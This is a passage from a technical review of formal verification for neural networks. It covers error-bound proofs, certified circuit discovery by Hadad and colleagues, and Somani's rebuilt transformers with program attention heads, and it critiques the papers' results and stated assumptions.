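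Even if all the constants are valid, the final bound is useless. Andric reports that it is many orders of magnitude above the measured maximum of 2.13. If every block had the smallest of the five constants, an error of 0.002 in the first block would by itself add more than 10¹⁰⁰ to the bound. The MLP constants may also not apply to the relevant activations, because these constants hold only within a ball whose radius is smaller than a difference of 2.13.

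An editing experiment gives a rough idea of how loose the constants are. Andric reduced the output of TinyLlama's block-15 MLP to a third of its normal size to see whether the model would refuse harmful requests more often. By a keyword-based measure, refusals rose from none to 3 out of 12, while the answers to 12 harmless requests remained acceptable. The edit changed the block's output by at most 4.26 and the model's final activations by at most 42.23, so the six later blocks magnified the change about tenfold. The smallest of the listed constants would allow magnification by a factor of about 10³¹. Other changes might grow much more than tenfold, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of test.

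The measured errors are also inconsistent. The paper lists 0.024 as both the worst error for block 15 and the average error on the stress prompts. About 95% of tokens had errors of at most 0.01, so the other 5% must have averaged more than 0.25. By the paper's own definitions, the worst error must therefore be at least ten times the listed value. With all Lipschitz constants set to 1, the sum could then be too low even for the prompts Andric tested. The largest of the five listed errors is 0.041, and 22 errors of that size add up to only 0.90, less than half of the measured 2.13.

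### Errors without structure

Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives a bound for the worst case, in which each block magnifies most strongly in the direction of the error it receives from earlier blocks. Suppose activations have 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, and each of 11 blocks doubles a different coordinate and leaves the others alone. Every block has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 2,048. But no coordinate doubles more than once, so the whole chain magnifies an error by at most 2. This tighter bound has a short proof because we can say which coordinate each block doubles.

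Gross and colleagues had no such description for the four noise-like remainders of the QK table in their Max-of-4 network. The shortest proofs must avoid multiplying out the remainders, and the bounds that avoid this multiplication are far above the true error.

| Method | Bound on the largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders out (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply their largest singular values | 43 |
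| Apply the max row-diff trick to one matrix after another | 97 |
| Multiply their Frobenius norms | 2,732 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes very little computation, but here it overstates the error by a factor of nearly 1,500. Attention scores differ by about 7 between consecutive tokens and by about 440 between the smallest and largest tokens. An error as large as the Frobenius bound of 2,732 could therefore reverse the ranking of any two tokens by attention score. An error of 97, the row-diff bound, could reverse the ranking of tokens up to 13 apart. Proofs using the row-diff bound certified an average accuracy of 31.6%.

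The true error is so much smaller because most of its parts cancel. Each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, because the product has three inner dimensions of size 32. If all the terms had size s and the same sign, the entry would be 32,768s. If their signs varied at random, it would typically be about √32,768 × s, or 181s. After only three matrix multiplications, the worst case is therefore about 181 times the typical one.

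A proof cannot assume that the signs are random, because the weights of a trained network are fixed numbers. It has to rule out the possibility that the signs line up. Carrying out the multiplication would do this, but it would give up the saving in computation. An interpretation can shorten a proof when it describes a pattern, such as "attend to larger tokens". The remainders are what is left after the known patterns are removed, so the interpretation gives no further help with them. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why small errors do not compound from layer to layer.

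They also tested how random the remainders are by replacing their entries with random values drawn from the same distribution. Over 100 trials, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The remainders therefore contain some structure that increases the error, but far too little to justify the worst-case bounds.

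### The cost of tracking correlations

A verifier could in principle discover the cancellation by tracking how activations depend on one another. Commenters discussed whether this is computationally feasible in response to Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that argued for basing AI safety on mathematical proof. One commenter offered to bet that a proposed project would not achieve nontrivial bounds, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and number formats vary. A defender of the proposal replied that a proof could use intervals guaranteed to contain the true values and show that the output intervals avoid the unsafe region.

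A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* objected that intervals would "blow up massively" on a model such as Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, and noted that interval arguments already fail on tiny models trained on toy tasks because of imperfect weights, not rounding. The defender agreed that plain intervals can be very loose, but pointed to methods that capture correlations, to branch and bound, and to AI systems that prove theorems. The reply in a further comment was that such methods do improve on intervals, but that a much better bound would require far more computation, since tracking all possible correlations takes exponential time.

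That is true of all correlations, but a proof may need only a few. A layer with 768 activations has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets of activations, too many to store, but only 294,528 pairs, which a computer can store easily. It is hard to know in advance which relations matter. The pairing of cancelling neurons and the argument about pure sequences both made proofs much shorter, but a general method would have to discover those facts by itself.

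Gross makes a stronger claim, though not in reply to this discussion. He told AXRP that finding proofs of reasonable size is "in some sense" "understanding-complete", meaning that it requires understanding the network. If he is right, the objection applies to verifiers that work without an interpretation, and hybrid proofs are the way to avoid it. The Max-of-4 results support his claim where the network has a clear pattern, but they support the objection for the noise-like remainders, because even the people who understood the network best had to choose between a long calculation and a loose bound.

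The defender also suggested that people could require a complex network to produce a simple program or control policy, together with a proof that the program meets given safety requirements, instead of proving things about the network itself. Another comment predicted that systems under this requirement would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it covered every potentially dangerous application. The plan would provide guarantees about what the network produces but leave the network unexplained.

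### Estimates in place of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggest that another way to deal with compounding errors is to replace the worst case with a "heuristic" estimate of the typical case. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The idea is to treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and to revise the estimate when someone finds one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Christiano founded that works on such estimates, funded the Max-of-4 study.

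The four noise-like matrices show how much more accurate such an estimate could be than a bound. Their Frobenius norms multiply to 1,932, which is an upper limit on the norm of their product. If the matrices were independent and random, each multiplication over an inner dimension of 32 would make the typical norm smaller than this limit by a factor of √32. Three multiplications give a factor of 181, so the estimate is 10.7. This is within about 11% of the true norm, which is about 12, and it uses the same four numbers as the loosest bound in the table.

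But the estimate is not a bound, and here it is too low. The random replacements also underestimate the largest difference within a row, giving 1.31 instead of 1.85. An underestimated residual in the margin condition could lead someone to certify inputs that the network gets wrong, so a method that relies on these estimates is not sound. One could add a safety factor, but the assumption of independence does not determine how large it should be.

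The assumption also works only after the interpretation has removed the main patterns. If we applied it to the original four matrices, we would miss the strong preference for larger tokens, which exists because training aligned the matrices. A heuristic estimate still needs a mechanistic interpretation, but it doesn't need a separate explanation for why the residuals cancel.

How much the loss of soundness matters depends on the claim. The commenter who objected to intervals considered it reasonable to treat rounding errors as random, as long as no adversary controls them. A heuristic estimate may be good enough for a claim about average accuracy, which tolerates a few exceptions. It is much less suitable for a claim about every input in a region, because an attacker can search for an input on which the errors add up instead of canceling.

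## Using a verifier to check that a circuit matches the whole network

The proofs described so far use an interpretation to establish something about a network. A verifier can also test the interpretation itself, by checking whether a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the whole network's output for every input in a region. Any input where the difference exceeds the tolerance disproves the claim that the circuit matches the network throughout that region.

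Hadad and colleagues developed this approach in *Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They use the verifier to check finished circuits and, during a search, to decide which components a circuit doesn't need.

### Varying the input or the patched values

Write f_G(z) for the network's output on an input z, and f_C(z | α) for the output of circuit C on the same input when the components outside the circuit hold the values α. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's throughout a region Z:

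‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The patched values α are constants here, and the experiments set them to zero. Z contains every point within distance ε of one of a few chosen inputs x₁, …, x_k. In the experiments, this means each number in the input may change by at most ε.

A circuit is patching-robust if it tolerates a whole range of patched values. Let H(Z) be the set of activations that the components outside the circuit take together when the network runs on inputs in Z. For each chosen input xⱼ, the definition requires

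‖f_C(xⱼ | α) − f_G(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

H(Z) contains only values that the components can take, which may not include zero. Unlike an average, it does not depend on a sample of inputs.

Suppose a network outputs a + b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = 0.2 ReLU(x − 0.5). The circuit contains only a, and the tolerance is 0.05. Within 0.1 of the input x = 1, b ranges from 0.08 to 0.12. Replacing b with zero causes an error of up to 0.12, so the circuit is not input-robust. But it is patching-robust, because b is 0.1 at x = 1, and replacing it with any value from 0.08 to 0.12 causes an error of at most 0.02. If x could vary by 1 instead of 0.1, b could take any value from 0 to 0.3, and the circuit would no longer be patching-robust.

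Patching-robustness over a small region is a weak test of whether the removed components matter. Their patched values come from inputs very similar to the original, so they still carry almost the same information. If the region shrinks to the original input alone, every circuit passes, even one with no components.

### Putting the network and the circuit side by side

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN bounds the output of one network, but both definitions compare two. Hadad and colleagues combine them into a single network with two branches, which they call a siamese encoding. For input-robustness, the construction has four steps:

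1. Copy the circuit and place it beside the full network.
2. Set the components missing from the copy to the constants α.
3. Feed the same input z to both branches, and let z range over Z.
4. Output the scores of both branches, and have the verifier prove that they never differ by more than δ.

For patching-robustness, the two branches receive separate inputs. One runs the full network on a varying input z in Z, only to supply activations. The other runs the circuit on the fixed input xⱼ and copies each missing activation from its counterpart in the full network. The verifier compares the circuit's scores with the precomputed constant f_G(xⱼ). Because all the copied activations come from a single run on z, the encoding excludes combinations of values that never occur together, although the verifier's approximations may reintroduce some of these combinations.

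A version with three branches checks both properties at once. The network and the circuit share an input z, and a second copy of the network computes the patched values from an independent input z′.

Proving that two branches nearly agree can be difficult. In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues joined two identical copies of a network in this way and tried to prove that their outputs were equal. The verifier ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly, which is incomplete, could not prove it however long it ran. α,β-CROWN is much stronger than either, but it still bounds each branch's neurons with separate lines, as in the earlier example of two copies of one neuron. Tracking the difference between paired neurons would avoid much of the resulting loss of precision, but Hadad and colleagues rely on the general-purpose verifier instead.

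### Four degrees of minimality

The whole network matches itself, so a matching circuit is informative only if it leaves out part of the network. Hadad and colleagues define four increasingly strict senses in which a circuit can be minimal. They call a circuit faithful if it meets the researcher's chosen matching condition, such as input-robustness.

The paper illustrates the definitions with the toy exclusive-or network described earlier, in which v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ is always 0. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs when the components outside it are set to zero.

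| Type of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing only one of them makes the circuit unfaithful. Removing both leaves v₁, which is still faithful, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit v₂, v₄ is subset-minimal, but it is twice as large as necessary.

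Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit and say that it meets none of the stricter definitions. This is a mistake, because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a correct example, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ has no effect.

### Searching for a small circuit

Each search starts with the whole network and removes components as long as the circuit stays faithful. Each faithfulness check is a verifier query that may take many seconds, so the number of queries largely determines the running time.

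The simplest search goes through the components once, usually from output to input, and removes each one the circuit can do without. This takes one verifier query per component. The exhaustive version repeats the pass until no more components can be removed. This guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of queries can grow with the square of the network's size.

Binary search puts the components in a fixed order and looks for a point where removing the first m is safe but removing the first m + 1 is not. It starts by removing half of them, then tries more if that is safe and fewer if it is not. The resulting circuit is quasi-minimal, because removing the next component would break it.

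| Search | Guaranteed result | Growth in queries | Queries for 72 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | Logarithmic | 7 |
| Single pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | Linear | 72 |
| Repeated passes | Locally minimal | Quadratic | Up to 2,628 |

More queries do not always give a smaller circuit. In the toy network, a single pass can remove only v₆, whatever the order, which leaves five components. Repeating the pass removes no more. Binary search from v₆ to v₁ starts by removing v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, which happens to work, and ends with three components. None of these searches is certain to find the circuit containing only v₁.

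Hadad and colleagues prove that such failures occur in infinitely many networks. Their example is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x on [0, 1], built from three hidden components. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though x alone gives the same output. Cancelling pairs, which loosened the bounds in earlier examples, also prevent the search from finding smaller circuits.

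### When one pass is enough

A matching condition is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. Under such a condition, a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and take any component i that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested i, the circuit without i still contained all of C′, so by monotonicity it was faithful. The search would then have removed i, which contradicts i being in C.

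Exact agreement under zero-patching is not monotonic. In the toy network, v₁ is faithful, but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a stricter condition, which requires a circuit to be both input-robust over Z and patching-robust over Z′. Their theorem assumes that Z′ contains Z and that the network's activations over Z′ are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one input in Z′ gives some components certain values, and another input in Z′ gives other components certain values, then a single input in Z′ produces all those values together.

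They assume closure without testing it on their networks, and the assumption is very demanding. The second layer's activations are a function of the first layer's, so the first layer's values from one input can occur with the second layer's values from another only if the second layer gives the same output for both inputs. Taken literally, closure therefore requires every layer after the first to be constant over the region.

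Without closure, monotonicity can fail even for the stricter condition. Suppose a and b both copy an input x between 0 and 1, c = ReLU(a − b), and the network outputs a + c. Since a and b are equal, c is always 0 and the network outputs x. The circuit containing only a is faithful because the patched value of c is also 0. If we add c to the circuit, c is computed with a from one input and b from another, so it can be as large as 1 and the larger circuit is not faithful.

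The theorem thus gives little assurance that circuits found in trained networks are subset-minimal. A search may still find subset-minimal circuits in practice, because closure is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. The verifier's proof that a circuit matches the network does not depend on how the search found the circuit.

### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than the smallest faithful one. Trying every possible circuit would find the smallest, but 34 components give about 17 billion circuits. Hadad and colleagues reduce the work by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the matching condition is monotonic, one query is enough to test a group. The group is a blocking set if removing it from the full network leaves a circuit that is not faithful.

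Suppose a network needs component a and at least one of b and c. Its minimal blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each, and the smallest sets that do this, {a, b} and {a, c}, are also the smallest faithful circuits. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for any monotonic condition, a smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set, is a cardinally minimal circuit. Conversely, a minimum hitting set of all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set.

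The algorithm tests single components first, then pairs, then larger groups. After each round, a standard solver finds a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far, and the verifier checks whether that set is faithful. In the example, the first round finds only the blocking set {a}. The hitting set {a} is not faithful, but it proves that a faithful circuit needs at least one component. The second round finds {b, c}. The new minimum hitting set has two components and is faithful, so no faithful circuit is smaller.

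Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The bound is valid only if the condition is monotonic and each blocking set comes from a real counterexample. A search that counts a timeout as a failed match could list a set that is not blocking and overstate the minimum size.

### Circuits that match near three images

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small vision networks. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a fully connected network with 10,479 parameters. Its components are its neurons, in layers of 13, 11 and 10 (34 in total, although the paper also gives 31). The other three networks are convolutional, and their components are filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in an image. One network classifies everyday objects (CIFAR-10), another classifies traffic signs (GTSRB), and the third,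 TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway.

Each search used three correctly classified test images from one class and looked for one circuit that matched the network around all three. TaxiNet has no classes, so its searches used images with small prediction errors. There were 129 batches of three images for GTSRB and 100 for each of the other datasets. The researchers compared a verified search with a sampling-based one. Both made a single pass and used zero-patching, but the sampling-based search checked each removal only on the three images. α,β-CROWN then checked the resulting circuits over the surrounding regions.

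| Dataset | Components | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Sampled circuit, average size | Sampled circuits certified robust | Verified circuit, average size | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
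| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust by design, because the search removes a component only after the verifier has certified the removal. Most of the sampled circuits failed, although the verified ones were only 0.7 to 3.3 components larger on average. On MNIST, the verified circuits contained most of the neurons in the sampled circuits and some others.

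The sampling-based search is a weak baseline because it never tests points near the images. A search that also tried random or adversarial points in each region would probably find circuits that fail less often. The comparison shows that checking three images is not enough, but not how much a proof adds beyond more thorough testing. There was plenty of time for more tests, since every sampling-based search took less than half a second on average and the verified searches took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

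Hadad and colleagues overstate their results when they say that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits. On CIFAR-10, 73.7% of the sampled circuits were robust at a radius of 0.007. On MNIST, the share fell from 46% at 0.005 to 19.2% at 0.01 and zero at 0.05.

These percentages exclude circuits whose final check timed out, which made up between 1% and 5% of the total, depending on the dataset. Each query had 45 seconds for branch and bound.

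### What the tolerance allows

For the three classifiers, the main experiments compare only the score of the correct class. The circuit's other scores may differ from the network's by any amount, so the circuit can pass the test and still choose a different class. It can even drop the output neurons for the other classes. An input-robust circuit in these experiments therefore explains the correct class's score but not the network's choice between classes.

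On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria with the same radius. One requires the correct class to stay ahead of its original runner-up by at least half the original margin. The other requires all ten of the circuit's scores to stay within 4.0 of the network's.

| Criterion on MNIST | Sampled circuit, average size | Sampled circuits certified robust | Verified circuit, average size |
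|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's score within 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| All scores within 4.0 | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

The verified circuits kept about 28 of the 34 neurons when all ten scores had to match, even with a looser tolerance for each score. Much of the reduction in the main experiment therefore came from requiring only one of the ten scores to match.

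In the MNIST experiments, the verifier also failed to certify some harmless removals. Nine of the 34 neurons produce the other classes' scores, and removing them cannot change the correct class's score, so no circuit needs more than 25 neurons under the main criterion. At a radius of 0.05, however, the verified circuits averaged 28.75 neurons, so some of them must have kept neurons that had no effect on the tested score. To certify the removal of such a neuron, the verifier has to prove that two copies of the same calculation give the same number, which is the test that ReluVal and DeepPoly failed.

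A verified circuit may include a neuron because the neuron matters or because the verifier ran out of time while checking whether it could be removed. Only a counterexample shows that removing the neuron breaks the match with the whole network, and only for the circuit as it stood when the search tested that neuron.

### Circuits with varying patched values

To test patching-robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the verified search with ordinary searches that replace missing activations with zeros or with averages over 100 training images. They then checked all the circuits against the full range of activations that arise near each image.

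| Dataset | Radius ε | Tolerance δ | Zero-patching: size, share robust | Mean-patching: size, share robust | Verified: size | Time for verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
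| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The final checks timed out more often here, in 2% of cases for TaxiNet, 6.2% for GTSRB, 12% for MNIST and 31% for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 percentages cover only about two thirds of the circuits. The verified CIFAR-10 circuits also kept an average of 65.6 of the network's 72 filters, so they simplify it very little.

On MNIST the verified circuits were smaller than those from either ordinary search, probably because the patched values come from images almost identical to the original, so the removed neurons still supply roughly the right values. The verified circuits grew from an average of 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05, which supports this explanation. Testing whether the removed neurons carry needed information would require patched values from very different images, and bounds over such a large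 region would be much looser.

In a third experiment, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit for each of 50 MNIST images to have both kinds of robustness, with a radius of 0.01 for the input and 0.012 for the patched values. They searched for blocking sets among groups of up to three neurons, which can take up to 6,579 queries per image, and ran 14 processes in parallel with a limit of 30 seconds per query. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from its blocking sets, and some single-pass circuits matched the bound exactly. The verifier also certified some of the hitting sets as faithful. Binary search was the fastest method but gave larger circuits than the single pass. These results are consistent with monotonicity but do not prove it.

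In one case, the search removed every neuron and the empty circuit still passed, because the patched activations alone kept the output within the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case from the results, but it illustrates the weakness of small patching regions.

### Which parts suffice, and what they compute

A certificate shows that a set of components is sufficient to reproduce an output within a tolerance, but it does not describe the algorithm they carry out. In the toy network, for example, v₁ alone and v₂ with v₄ both reproduce the output exactly but work differently. Testing an account of what a circuit computes requires comparing the circuit with a symbolic description, as *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does with small reference programs.

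Hadad and colleagues informally examined what some components do. For one CIFAR-10 image of a bird, the verified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. On an adversarially altered copy of the image, this filter responded strongly and positively to the area below the bird, where much of the alteration was. The three first-layer filters in both circuits responded negatively or weakly there. The researchers suggest that the extra filter may help stabilise the circuit, but they base this on a single image and have not proven it.

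The certificates are also local. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the GTSRB radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. The searches produced a new circuit for each batch of three images, so a certificate for three pictures of a 7 does not show whether the same neurons suffice for other 7s. *Certified Circuits* addresses this dependence on the chosen data. It runs a circuit-discovery method on random subsets of a dataset and certifies that the decisions about which components to include are stable. It does not certify that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous region.

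A verifier may be able to cover larger regions when the property is easier to prove. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proposes a form of equivalence for comparing whole networks that is based on the network's confidence and can cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen points. Nobody has yet applied it to circuits.

For language models, even defining a suitable region takes some work, because a small change to the numbers that represent a word may not match any other word. Ladner and Althoff start from a word's synonyms and take every weighted average of their numerical representations. They do this for each word in a sentence to get a continuous region that contains every combination of synonyms, without having to list them all.

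Checking a circuit from a large language model would usually require a further comparison. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in the original model do not yet scale to the most advanced systems, so researchers often trace them in a model with substitute MLPs, such as transcoders. To show that the circuit matches the original, a verifier would have to prove both that the circuit's outputs stay within δ₁ of the modified model's and that the modified model's outputs stay within δ₂ of the original's. The circuit's guaranteed error would then be δ₁ + δ₂.

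## Rebuilding a model so that a solver can check its circuits

Hadad and colleagues did not modify the networks they tried to verify, and their verifier sometimes ran out of time. One can instead make the proof easy by replacing the operations that a solver handles badly, then retraining the network to recover the lost performance. The proof then covers only the rebuilt network.

Researchers had rebuilt transformers for verification before anyone applied the idea to circuits. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) set out to compute the exact distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one, for small transformers that predict when a car will leave its lane. They replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear function and removed the division from LayerNorm. An optimiser could then represent the network exactly, although attention still multiplied variables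 together.

The July 2026 revision of Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* takes this approach to circuits. In the main task, the prompt contains an opening single or double quotation mark, and the model must predict the matching closing mark. In a second task, it must predict the matching type of bracket.

### Four claims about a circuit

Somani defines a circuit by its edges, the connections between components, and sets all other connections to zero. Each claim covers a fixed list of prompts and a few candidate answers, such as the two closing marks. The circuit's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

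| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every listed prompt, the circuit's choice matches the answer of a short symbolic program |
| Invariance | The choice is the same for listed pairs of prompts that differ only in irrelevant content |
| Edge necessity | For each edge, deleting it changes the choice on at least one listed prompt |
| Robustness | On every listed prompt, the choice survives any change of up to ε in each coordinate of the final activations |

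Equivalence implies invariance whenever the symbolic program gives the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Edge necessity makes the circuit locally minimal, but not necessarily subset-minimal. The claims compare only the two closing marks, so the model could rank some other word in its vocabulary above both.

Robustness has an exact formula if no normalisation comes between the final activations and the scores. Let r be the vector of final activations. Somani calls it the final residual, because it is a running total to which each layer adds, so the word has a different meaning there from the unexplained remainder in a hybrid proof. The score of candidate t is wₜ · r + bₜ, where wₜ and bₜ are fixed output weights. The margin of the chosen answer y over t is therefore

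mₜ = (w_y − wₜ) · r + b_y − bₜ.

If we add a change δ to r, the margin changes by (w_y − wₜ) · δ. With every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε, the worst change moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of the matching entry in w_y − wₜ. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of those entries, which is the L1 norm ‖w_y − wₜ‖₁. The choice is safe as long as ε is below

ρ = minₜ mₜ / ‖w_y − wₜ‖₁.

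For example, if the margin is 0.4 and the weight difference is (2, −1, 1), the norm is 4 and the radius is 0.1. Moving the coordinates by −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 lowers the margin by exactly 0.4 and produces a tie, so no larger radius is valid. The bound is exact because only one linear step follows the change. It doesn't show which changes to the prompt are safe, because those pass through the earlier layers first.

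### Proofs on a very small model

Somani first verified all four properties on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Each task had 128 possible inputs, and training continued until the model answered all of them correctly.

Normalisation complicated the proofs even at this size. Somani had replaced LayerNorm with BandNorm, which subtracts the mean and then keeps the sum of the positive entries and the sum of the negative entries within fixed limits. BandNorm is piecewise linear, but the robustness proof works only if the activations stay on one linear piece throughout the allowed change. In one retrained model, half of each task's inputs lay too close to a boundary between pieces, so the verifier returned "unknown" for them, although no test had found a change that altered the answer. A model without normalisation has no such boundaries, and the formula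 for ρ applied directly.

For circuits that a solver can't encode, Somani also tried training a small ReLU network to copy the circuit's answers, then searching for a symbolic program that matches the copy. On the bracket task, a solver proved that the program and the copy agreed on every input in a bounded domain. On the quote task, the best program matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found an input where the two differed, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program gave the expected double mark while the circuit gave a single one, so the program described the task correctly but not the circuit.

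### What each substitution removes

Somani replaced four operations in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The table shows the resulting increases in average loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. An ordinary model trained in the same way had a loss of 3.1340.

| Original operation | Replacement | Obstacle removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Sparsemax | Exponentials | 0.0633 |
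| GELU, a smooth activation function | LeakyReLU | Curves with no exact linear form | Not measured alone |
| LayerNorm | Fixed scaling | Division by a varying quantity | 0.0087 |
| Query-key scores in chosen heads | Short programs | Products of varying quantities | Not measured alone |

Sparsemax also turns scores into weights that sum to one, but by subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero. Scores of 0.5 and 0 become weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0. Softmax gives the second pair weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two linear pieces.

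At this scale, BandNorm raised the loss by 0.1840, which increases perplexity by about 20%. Somani therefore trained the model with LayerNorm and removed it afterwards, extending the method in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). That method replaces the standard deviation with a constant in one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tunes the model between removals. The remaining operation is linear and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Somani's version took 5,000 training steps on 1.3 billion tokens.

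The increase of 0.0087 probably understates the effect of removing LayerNorm, because it compares the result with the model before the extra training steps. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small with extra training, the loss fell from 3.1006 to 3.0797. But a control that kept LayerNorm and received the same extra training reached 3.0126, so the removal raised the loss by 0.0671. The correction for Somani's model may be smaller, since it had already trained on OpenWebText for a long time.

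### Attention heads as short programs

Attention remains nonlinear with sparsemax because the scores are products of queries and keys, and the resulting weights multiply values that also depend on the input.

Somani removes them by replacing the part of a head that selects which positions to attend to. The resulting program head selects positions with a rule, such as "attend to every position that holds a quotation mark". Rules can combine token identities, absolute and relative positions, and fixed offsets with logical operators. The head keeps two trained matrices, W_V and W_O, which determine what it copies from the selected positions and how that affects the output. The rule's selection is fixed for a given prompt, so the head's output is a linear function of the activations it reads.

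Programs can also approximate attention heads in ordinary models, but the test of success is much weaker. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. They scored each program by how much its pattern overlapped with the head's, then replaced heads with programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average in the most favourable case. In TinyLlama, however, programs did no better than zeros as replacements until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads replaced contributed little, so a program could match their patterns closely without explaining anything the model needed.

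Somani uses overlap only as a diagnostic, because different attention patterns can lead to the same answer. Somani accepts a program only if it leaves the choice between candidates unchanged on every listed prompt.

A more radical option is to design the whole model to be converted into a program. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies such a design, in which training gradually forces every head and MLP to make discrete choices. The finished model is then converted into Python code. The conversion can lose accuracy, though. One partly trained addition model got 90.50% of its answers entirely right, while the program extracted from it got 14.16%. The code can also be hard to follow. Two programs that rank numbers by frequency each run to more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes but not the full algorithm.

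### Keeping the model from routing around the program

A newly installed program rarely fits the rest of the network perfectly, so the model needs some retraining. But ordinary training rewards correct answers however the model produces them. The other heads can still read the quotation mark, and they may learn to do the task themselves.

In Somani's small models, retraining on the task alone could make the program irrelevant to the answer. Somani then trained the models so that deleting individual heads would hurt performance, but the mechanism could move to a new head. A stricter version deleted heads singly and together, and applied the training objective to the circuit alone as well as to the full model. Even then, extracting the circuit again sometimes revealed another route, which required more training. The final small circuits contained no active query-key products, and all four properties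 held.

At GPT-2 scale, Somani avoided this chase by freezing every parameter except W_V and W_O in the program heads during retraining. These two matrices affect the model only through the heads' output. If that output is set to zero, the model computes exactly the same function before and after retraining, on every possible input. Any improvement from retraining must therefore depend on the program heads.

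This argument is short and needs no solver. Somani published cryptographic hashes of the frozen parameters so that others can confirm the parameters did not change. The argument rules out new bypasses, but any that already existed remain in the full model. It also does not guarantee that the program's output goes straight to the scores, because later layers can read that output too.

### The quote circuit at GPT-2 scale

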